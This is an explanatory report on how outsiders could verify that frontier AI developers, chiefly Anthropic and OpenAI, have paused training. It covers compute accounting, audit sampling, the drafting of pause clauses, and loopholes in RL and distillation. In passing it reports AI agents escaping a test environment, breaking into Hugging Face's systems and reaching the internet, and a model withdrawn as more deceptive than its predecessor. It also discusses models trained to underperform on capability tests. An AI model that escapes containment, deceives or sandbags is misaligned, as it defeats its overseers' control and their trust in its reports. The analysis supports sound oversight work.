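# Verifying that a frontier AI developer has stopped training

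## What outsiders must establish when a developer says it has stopped

A training pause is a stated period in which an AI developer does not do a defined kind of training or scaling. To verify a pause, outsiders must establish that the developer has kept to it. This became a practical problem in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, each announced that they had stopped or postponed part of their training.

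The more recent announcement came from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning the match between its behavior and what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had forced the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. In the same essay, he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

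Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale internal research, which will recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that dozens of technical staff had left the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams for safety and security work, with more than 100 people to follow, and that Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. An outsider watching Anthropic in December should therefore expect its chips and engineers to be busy whether or not the company is keeping its word.

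Critics questioned the pause within hours. When StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would normally spend the time and computing power on the next stage anyway. Another replied that an insider would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham. The critic who writes the newsletter techtrenches.dev argued that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining begins. That may be too strong, since Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who might see those dates. The same critic accepts that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay.

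The objection does show that Amodei made two claims. One is that no pretraining of the next model takes place before January, which computing records could in principle support or refute. The other is that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. That claim is about a plan, so records of what the chips did can't settle it. Only dated planning documents or the people who wrote them could support it.

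### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

In response to specific events, OpenAI had stopped work that was already under way. In July, a group of its AI agents escaped a testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra and that it was pausing some work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). In an 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for a wider slowdown.

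For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for deployment. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts. The company also held back its largest planned RL run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), as did Astra workloads that already met the new security standards. A significant number of other Astra workloads waited for better-protected environments. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had "paused frontier training efforts". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put it more narrowly as "some frontier RL training", quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The word "some" matters to anyone checking the claim because other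 training continued.

The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI ended that run permanently. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, it then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. This wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" modifies only "inference", all training of those models stopped. If it modifies the whole list, pretraining could have continued, since a model in pretraining uses no tools. By 23 October, OpenAI was writing about resuming frontier training with stronger defenses in a section of *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

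The press accounts rest on OpenAI's own posts, Altman's message and a briefing by Mia Glaese, the company's head of research, who is quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. These people were in a position to know, and OpenAI had little obvious reason to invent a story about its own security failures, but their statements still come from the company whose conduct is in question.

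### How a developer makes a frontier model

A language model starts as a very large set of weights with random values. In pretraining, software has the model predict what comes next in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words and word fragments, typically for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant or an agent.

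Post-training covers all changes to the weights after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of a model with its weights held fixed, such as to answer a customer's question. In practice, post-training and inference overlap, because RL requires the model to produce enormous numbers of attempts, which is itself inference.

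Training software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that the developer does not lose the whole run if a machine breaks. A developer that halts a run can resume it later from the last checkpoint, even in another building, with almost no loss of progress. It can also start post-training from a checkpoint of an unfinished pretraining run. Proof that a run halted on a given day therefore does not show that nobody resumed it elsewhere the next day.

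All these stages run on the same kind of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or counterparts such as Google's TPUs. Engineers mount several chips in each server and connect the servers with very fast networks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work on one model. The developer may own the data center or rent capacity from a cloud company. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. They often measure use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

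The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the unit is the FLOP, a single operation. The total follows from four quantities:

**FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time**

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilization is the fraction of that peak a run achieves, which stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose a hypothetical cluster has 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilization for six weeks, or 3.63 million seconds, it would perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.63 million, or about 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would use roughly 100 million GPU-hours.

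An outsider can look up the chips' peak speed and may be able to estimate their number. Utilization and running time depend on how the developer operates the chips, so an outsider's estimates of them could be far off. If utilization could be anywhere between 30% and 50%, the run in the example could have used anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could also make a forbidden run less conspicuous by using a tenth of the chips and reaching the same total in sixty weeks, but it would gain little from doing so during a pause of only six weeks.

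### Proving a negative

One good piece of evidence is enough to show that a training run took place, but to show that none did, a developer has to account for everything it did instead. In practice, it would declare its chips and the work they did, and outsiders would check the declaration for what nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if every entry is true and complete if it leaves nothing out.

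Correctness is the easier of the two to establish because an inspector has specific statements to check. If the developer states that 8,000 chips spent a particular day answering customers' questions, the inspector can ask for the logs, compare them with the customers' bills or run part of the work again. When an entry is missing, the inspector has no statement to check. Suppose a developer controls 550,000 H100-equivalents but declares only 500,000, and truthfully reports how those are used. An inspector would find no false statements in the report, while the other 50,000 chips, at the utilization assumed above, put about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a hidden run in six weeks, half the run in the earlier example. To catch it, the inspector needs a count of chips that does not come from the developer, perhaps based on sales records or electricity use.

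Anthropic's published safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Longer reports from the company would not solve this problem.

### Missed violations, false alarms and sampling

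A check can miss forbidden training, or it can raise a false alarm when the developer has kept to the pause. Making a check more sensitive usually reduces missed violations but causes more false alarms. If inspectors query every job that links more than 1,000 chips, they will spend most of their time reviewing permitted work. But a violator will avoid being queried by using 49,000 chips if inspectors only query jobs above 50,000.

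No inspector could examine every record of a company that runs many thousands of computing jobs, so much depends on how far a random sample can go. Let *f* be the share of records that are false and *n* the number the inspector picks at random. Each pick turns up a true record with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of hitting at least one false record is what remains:

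**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 6% of the records are false and an inspector checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The size of the archive hardly affects this chance, which is why sampling is attractive. But if only 1% of the records are false, 50 checks find one about 39% of the time, and the inspector needs about 300 to get back to 95%.

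The result holds only under three conditions, which a determined violator would try to break. The inspector, not the developer, must choose which records to examine, and the developer must have finalized its records before it learns which ones the inspector wants. Inspectors must also recognize every false record they examine. If they recognize only half of them, the 95% drops to about 78%.

The chance of detection also depends on what the inspector samples, because *f* is a share of records, and one record may cover an hour on a single chip or a month on 50,000. A developer with 10,000 job records could enter its entire forbidden run as one of them, and 50 random picks would then have a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. Sampling GPU-hours instead of records fixes this, because a run that used 6% of the computing time then makes up 6% of what the inspector draws from. Neither method can detect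 work that the developer left out of the records. Such work adds nothing to *f*, so if everything in the records is true, *f* and the chance of detection are both zero, however large the sample.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If an inspector wrongly doubts one honest record in a hundred, then 50 checks of a fully compliant developer will produce at least one false alarm about 39% of the time. Treating a single suspicious record as proof of cheating would soon lead inspectors to accuse honest developers. Inspectors therefore need a way to follow up on doubts, which generally requires seeing more of the developer's confidential work than the first check did.

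### Who needs the proof

How much certainty outsiders need, and what they may see, depends on who they are. A rival developer wants to know whether it can wait too without falling behind. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival would need an answer during the pause. But a developer would be least willing to open its records to a rival, because they would reveal what it is working on. Competition law may also restrict such exchanges. Amodei's September proposals included antitrust waivers for the leading companies, and Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, objected to them in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

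A government with authority over the developer can, if the law allows, demand documents, question staff and enter buildings, and it can keep what it learns confidential. A foreign government has no such powers and must rely on an agreement, its own intelligence services or what it can observe from a distance. It may also suspect that the home government would cover for a leading domestic company, in which case a certificate from Washington would do little to reassure Beijing, or vice versa.

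A company can be liable for false statements to investors, which gives them some protection against an invented delay, but they do not ordinarily see records of individual computing jobs. They have a direct interest in whether a developer has stopped. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, although techtrenches.dev points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

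The public has the least evidence. It can read what the company publishes, what journalists find out and what outside assessors are free to disclose, such as the findings of METR, a nonprofit that recently examined internal data at Anthropic. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that independent auditing of AI companies would remain "company-controlled" until the companies settle their commitments and make them public. Even if an assessor has seen everything and is quite certain that a pause is real, the public must trust the assessor and trust that the developer did not choose which evidence was released.

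## Defining what a pause forbids

An assessor can certify that a developer has kept a promise only if breaking it would leave a trace the assessor can look for. The Institute for Progress says in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* that "pacing", the word Amodei and others use for slowing AI development, is vague enough to cover many policies. "Pause" is almost as vague. A developer might promise to start no new pretraining, to keep every run below a certain size, to build no model above a certain level of ability, to spend only a small share of its chips on making models more capable, or to wait before using a new model to help build the next. It could keep any one of these promises while doing everything the other four forbid.

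### No new pretraining run

Anthropic's delay is a promise of this kind. Anthropic would break it by pretraining a model from random weights on a large cluster. An embedded evaluator with access to the job records and checkpoints could find this run, and the pretraining engineers would already know about it. A cloud company renting out the chips would see that thousands of them were working together for weeks, but not necessarily what they were computing.

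A developer that has promised not to start a new pretraining run can still continue training a model it already has. It could train last year's model on another few trillion words, or move the idle chips to reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw the same weakness in planned AI laws, which assumed that progress came from larger pretraining runs while companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days while its other research continues.

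### No run above a set number of FLOP

A limit on FLOP applies to a run whatever the developer calls it. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. It defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's weights, including fine-tuning and RL, and proposes three limits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets a much higher threshold. Crossing it is legal but brings duties such as publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents. The last column of the table below applies each number to the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization.

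| Threshold | FLOP | What follows | Time for the cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, monitored training | 10²² | The developer needs approval before starting | 4 minutes |
| Draft agreement, post-training | 10²³ | Ban | 42 minutes |
| Draft agreement, any training run | 10²⁴ | Ban | 7 hours |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties | 29 days |

The separate limit for post-training deals with existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download. Governments can't stop people from using those, but they could prevent large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a developer that trained an old model on trillions more words would be subject to the tighter limit.

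The draft also requires governments to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where monitors can check its use. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast enough links or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculation, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming 50% utilization and a faster 8-bit number format.

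An assessor has to add up the operations in a run to find a breach, which requires the developer's logs or a good estimate of utilization. A count of chips may be enough to rule one out. Ten thousand H100s running at their 16-bit peak for six weeks would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and doubling their speed by using the 8-bit format would still leave the total below 10²⁶. A cloud company that knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long could do this calculation without seeing the customer's work.

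A developer can stay under a limit on computation and still train a more capable model by using each operation more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of about 13% more computation after six weeks, which hardly matters, but nine times as much after two years. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

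### No model above a capability threshold

If a pause is defined by a capability threshold, a breach is shown by a test score. The Associated Press reported that Amodei wants to rule out training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, and adding private tests that developers cannot prepare for.

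Only someone with access to unreleased models can run such tests, and the tests can detect a breach only once the model, or at least a checkpoint of it, exists. Until then all training is allowed, so neither the number of chips in use nor the size of the run is evidence of a breach. The result also depends on how the tester uses the model, since many models score higher with more time to reason or better software tools.

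A developer might delay testing a promising checkpoint, or train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the developer's research for signs of training to underperform. The fine-tuning should restore the hidden ability. Amodei's condition about safety improvements also requires judging whether the improvements are sufficient. Lifland expects disputes over such judgments to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is this immature.

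### A cap on compute for capabilities research

Another approach is to limit the share of a developer's compute used to make models more capable. The AI Futures Project would do this indirectly, by requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. In the strictest version, all compute must serve customers or stand idle, which amounts to a full pause on frontier training.

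Whether a company has breached this rule depends on the figures in its compute ledger, which assigns every GPU-hour to a use. Auditors with extensive access inside the company could check the ledger, but they would have to trust its labels or test them. The label "safety research" is difficult to test because much research improves both safety and capability. The project therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so that rivals could read the work if a company used its safety allocation for capabilities.

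"Inference for customers" can also be abused. A friendly outside firm could buy access to the model, have it attempt millions of programming problems, grade the attempts and sell them back to the developer as training data, while the chips were officially serving a customer. The project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. It concedes that a company could still stockpile data before the rule took effect, and that its engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

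A limit set as a percentage of a developer's compute also rises as the developer adds chips. For a developer with 550,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization, 5% comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks, and doubling its chips would double that. Small experiments can matter as well. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 advances in pretraining methods and doubted that compute caps would be enough on their own.

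### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

A waiting period restricts the use of a new model but not training. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" can help improve future frontier models, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months.

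The company's internal usage logs would show a breach if a new model wrote training code or analyzed experiments before the date it was allowed to. Employees and embedded evaluators could see this, but someone counting chips could not, because a chip does the same kind of work whether the model is improving a training program or a billing system.

Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day restriction. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues, the company itself draws the line between that work and capabilities research. An engineer could ask the new model how to make a training cluster more secure, and the same answer could include a way to run it faster. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such uses, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

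The wording "significantly greater" leaves another gap. A developer could improve its model in ten small steps, none of them significant, and immediately use each version to work on the next. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but he generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

### When a run starts, and whether it may finish

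Before the main pretraining run, engineers prepare data, reserve chips and make smaller trial runs to choose settings. The first change to the model's weights is the clearest marker of when the main run starts, since the training software can record its time. But a developer could call the first week of the main run a trial, save a checkpoint and continue from it after the pause. To prevent this, the rule must also forbid starting the main run from a trial checkpoint.

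Scher and colleagues avoid the problem for larger runs by requiring the developer to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the facility, must both approve in writing before training begins. They can then compare the run with what the developer declared. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power to cross the threshold. The law therefore covers a developer from the first day of a large run, but if the developer says that the run will stop below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the only evidence to the contrary would come from its plans and its staff.

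If a pause allows existing runs to finish, a developer can start one just before the pause begins. On the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster, that run could complete 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP during a six-week pause. An exemption for unfinished runs therefore needs a list of those runs, made before the developer knows when the pause will start, and a maximum size for each. The draft agreement is stricter. It requires a government that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the international body's approval.

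### Whether splitting a run resets the count

The draft's limits apply to each run, and its articles on definitions and training have no clause that adds successive runs together. Ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each would put 9 × 10²³ FLOP into one model, nine times the post-training limit, though no single round would exceed it. Inspectors could object, because each round is large enough to need their approval. Rounds below 10²² FLOP don't need approval, though monitors might notice a long series of them on the same chips. The draft is more explicit about divided hardware, since it forbids governments to split up clusters to escape monitoring.

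SB 53 counts a model's training compute cumulatively. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also interprets the count as cumulative. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then spends 3 × 10²⁵ on RL, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which crosses the 10²⁶ threshold although neither stage would alone. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier bill had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

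A cumulative compute count depends on knowing which earlier models each model was built from. If a developer trains a new model on text that an older model wrote, the new model gains much of the older one's ability but none of its weights. Under SB 53's wording, it is doubtful whether the older model's FLOP would count toward the new model's total, because the developer has not modified the older model.

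### Whether buying chips counts as scaling

Outsiders can see a new data center far more easily than a training run, so a ban on building them would be among the simplest to check. But it would not stop a training run on chips the developer already has, and it would block construction meant for serving customers. The Institute for Progress cites broad bans on new data centers as an example of poorly reasoned policy. Scher and colleagues would let chip production and sales continue among member countries if monitors can track each chip to a declared facility, although they would allow a limit on annual production to prevent stockpiling.

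Chips added during a short pause matter mainly after it ends. If a developer doubles a 100,000-chip cluster during a six-week pause, it can then complete a six-week training run in three weeks, all else being equal, and so recover half the delay. This breaks the pause if the developer promised to finish its next model six weeks later than planned, but not if it promised only to stop training for six weeks.

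### A specimen clause for six weeks

The clause below shows how a pause might deal with these problems. Its numbers are illustrative.

> (1) From 00:00 UTC on 1 March 2027 until 24:00 UTC on 11 April 2027, the Developer, its affiliates and anyone acting for them will not change the weights of any Large Model, on any hardware. (2) A Large Model is one with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training in total, counting all pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of that model and of every earlier model from which its weights descend. (3) The Developer will halt all training of Large Models before the period begins and give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of each model's latest checkpoint. (4) All other training, including inference that produces training data, will use at most 5 million GPU-hours in total. (5) The Developer will not later train a Large Model from weights, or on model-written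 data, that it produced during the period. (6) The Developer may run existing models for customers and staff. It may receive new chips but will not switch them on before the period ends.

| Phrase | What it makes checkable |
|---|---|
| "From 00:00 UTC … until 24:00 UTC" | An evaluator can compare the times in job records with two fixed dates. The developer can't end the pause early by declaring itself satisfied. |
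| "affiliates and anyone acting for them … on any hardware" | The count of chips has to include rented and partner clusters, and an assessor can question the companies that own them. |
| "will not change the weights" | Any update to a Large Model is a breach, so nobody has to decide whether a job was pretraining, fine-tuning or RL. |
| "in total, counting all …" | The developer must list each model's ancestors and their FLOP. It gains nothing by splitting a run. |
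| "a digital fingerprint" | This is a short code computed from the checkpoint file. If training later resumes from a different file, the codes will not match. |
| "at most 5 million GPU-hours" | The compute ledger must show a total equal to about 5,000 chips running nonstop. At 40% utilization that is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to train a Large Model from scratch, and the allowance does not grow with the fleet. |
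| "will not later train …" | An evaluator can examine the starting weights and the data list of the next large run. The part about data is the hardest in the clause to check, because a developer can misdate a file. |
| "will not switch them on" | Delivery records show which chips are new, and an inspector or an electricity meter can confirm that they are off. |

Under this clause the developer could not retrain a released model, even to repair a dangerous fault. It could still block certain requests or withdraw the model. If the parties want to allow retraining for repairs, they need to set a separate limit on it in GPU-hours. Otherwise the developer could continue its ordinary reinforcement learning by calling it repair.

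## Post-training, fine-tuning and small experiments during a pause

A developer that stops pretraining can carry on with most of its research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026, for the research organization Epoch AI) estimates how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the runs that produced their released models.

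| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (China) | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (China) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of OpenAI's money went to things such as trial runs, basic research and generating training data. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final runs, so if OpenAI had halted only pretraining in 2024, more than 90% of this spending could have continued.

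These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, though this figure somewhat understates the share. The estimates also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

The OpenAI figure is also old. Epoch AI puts the company's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Those totals include compute for serving customers, and neither company appears to have published what share of its 2026 compute goes to reinforcement learning. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, has leading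 companies moving compute from pretraining to post-training, synthetic data and experiments, but it can't substitute for published figures.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like serving customers

An RL run repeats a cycle in which copies of the model attempt a set of problems, scoring software grades the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights and sends them to the chips that generate the next attempts. Only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense. Generating the attempts is inference, much the same work a chip does when a customer asks the model to fix a program. One difference is that the model serving customers keeps the same weights for weeks, while an RL run replaces them over and over. Instruments inside the data center might detect those transfers, which a count of busy chips will not reveal.

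Generation takes most of the chip time even though it involves fewer operations than training. By a common rule of thumb, generating one word fragment takes about two operations for each weight in the model, and training on that fragment takes about six. But the model generates one fragment at a time, and the chips spend much of the generation time waiting for data from memory. If generation runs at 5% of peak speed and training at 35%, generation does a quarter of the operations but takes 70% of the chip time, and the whole run averages about 14% of peak speed. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining, and their appendix gives an even lower range for RL.

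A limit in FLOP is therefore looser for RL than for pretraining. On the same chips over the same six weeks, an RL run at 14% utilization performs about a third of the FLOP of a pretraining run at 40%. Both runs use the same number of GPU-hours, so a limit in GPU-hours would count them equally.

A developer might also generate and score attempts during the pause and change the weights afterwards. This would make the training somewhat less effective, because RL generally works best on attempts made by the current version of the model. But an evaluator who watched only for changes to the weights would see nothing wrong until the pause was over.

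A developer can also use RL to produce its next product without new pretraining. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to do further RL runs on the same pretrained base model and build future generations of GPT-6 from it. A company in that position could promise to do no pretraining for six weeks, perhaps without delaying its next release.

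### Fine-tuning, continued pretraining and distillation

To make either a small repair or a major upgrade to a model, a developer loads an existing checkpoint, feeds it text and adjusts the weights. The two jobs differ in the amount and choice of text, and the developer can pick any amount in between. By the rule of six operations per weight, fine-tuning a hypothetical model with one trillion weights on 200 million word fragments, perhaps to stop it from helping with a newly discovered type of cyberattack, takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Continuing its pretraining on another five trillion fragments takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about nine days on the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples.

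An insider can at least find continued pretraining on that scale easily, because it occupies a large cluster for days and the job records show which checkpoint it started from. Even with this evidence, the parties can still argue about whether the pause forbids it if the agreement is poorly worded.

Distillation is harder to detect. A developer trains one model (the student) on a large body of text written by another (the teacher). Suppose the trillion-weight model writes one trillion fragments and the developer trains a student a tenth its size on them. Writing the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 6 × 10²³. At the utilization figures used above for RL, about 96% of the chip time goes to inference on an existing model, which most versions of a pause allow.

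A student model does not usually surpass its teacher on every task, so distillation alone may not advance the frontier. But it lets a developer use the teacher's abilities with less compute, and the developer can use the compute it saves for more RL attempts or more automated research. The developer may also have unreleased models to use as teachers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic completed training runs for three internal models between July and October 2026. Anthropic could distill all three in December without breaking its promise about pretraining.

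Examining the student model afterwards gives weak evidence. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. That could mean Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers, but the web now contains a lot of text by Claude, and they give the self-identification little weight. The records of the company that runs the teacher model are better evidence. Anthropic was able to report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. When the teacher and student belong to the same developer, the developer under inspection holds those records.

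Rivals can also keep learning from a paused developer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream, because distillation is only one way to follow. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. If this is right, a pause also slows the followers, because they have fewer new models to learn from. A follower's learning does not count as a breach by the paused developer unless the follower is working on the developer's behalf.

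### Small experiments that settle the next large run

Before a training run that will occupy a cluster for weeks, engineers train a series of small models, each perhaps several times larger than the last, and measure each one's error. If the errors fall along a smooth curve, the engineers can extend it to predict the error of a much larger model. They repeat this with different data mixtures, designs and training settings, and use the best combination for the large run. Doing such experiments during a pause would make a developer's next large run better, even though they produce no new large model.

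Experiments can require very little computing power. Barnett (2025) examined the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) summarizes that study as finding that about half of the innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At 40% utilization, 10²¹ FLOP is about 700 GPU-hours. A thousand such experiments would take 700,000 GPU-hours, or seven hours on the 100,000-chip cluster.

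Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments but disappoint at larger scale. Scher also cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the run. A developer that wants to confirm that an idea works at larger scale therefore needs a bigger experiment, which is easier to notice. How much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research is still disputed, and Scher says there is no public answer.

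### Whether a six-week delay matters if research continues

Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two to three days depends on this point, because he assumes that research and development continue. The figure, about 6% of the 42 days, is the median result from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland and his colleagues think the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even double the estimate would be less than a week.

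For comparison, he estimates that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates hold only if Anthropic keeps the waiting period for every new model until then, but it has delayed pretraining just once so far.

The estimate depends on the model behind it, and the AI Futures Project is not neutral. It wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so it has reason to regard anything less as inadequate. Its assumption that research matters more than the timing of one run has some independent support. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to help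 from AI itself. But this is evidence only about why progress accelerated, and larger training runs may still account for much of the progress that was already happening. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish and that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

According to the Associated Press, Amodei calls the six weeks "substantial" because American companies are so close to one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay could halve that lead. It could also take away between about an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. Amodei is considering the lost lead over competitors, while Lifland is considering when dangerous capabilities will arrive,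 so they could both be right.

Anthropic has postponed a run, and Mathur reports that it is also moving staff, including senior technical leaders, to safety work and now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training. If those changes slow its research, the delay to dangerous capabilities could be longer than Lifland's figure. An evaluator could check whether the staff have moved, but would find it much harder to estimate how many days their absence delayed progress.

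Even if verifiers could confirm perfectly that pretraining had stopped, the pause might cause a delay of only two or three days. A pause meant to slow capabilities has to restrict some research, and verifiers then have to check that restriction as well.

### What makes a research restriction verifiable

Scher's paper is about a harder version of this problem, in which governments ban certain AI research under an international agreement and must check that nobody does it, even in secret. He starts from the draft agreement described earlier, of which he was the lead author, and does not try to settle which research it should ban.

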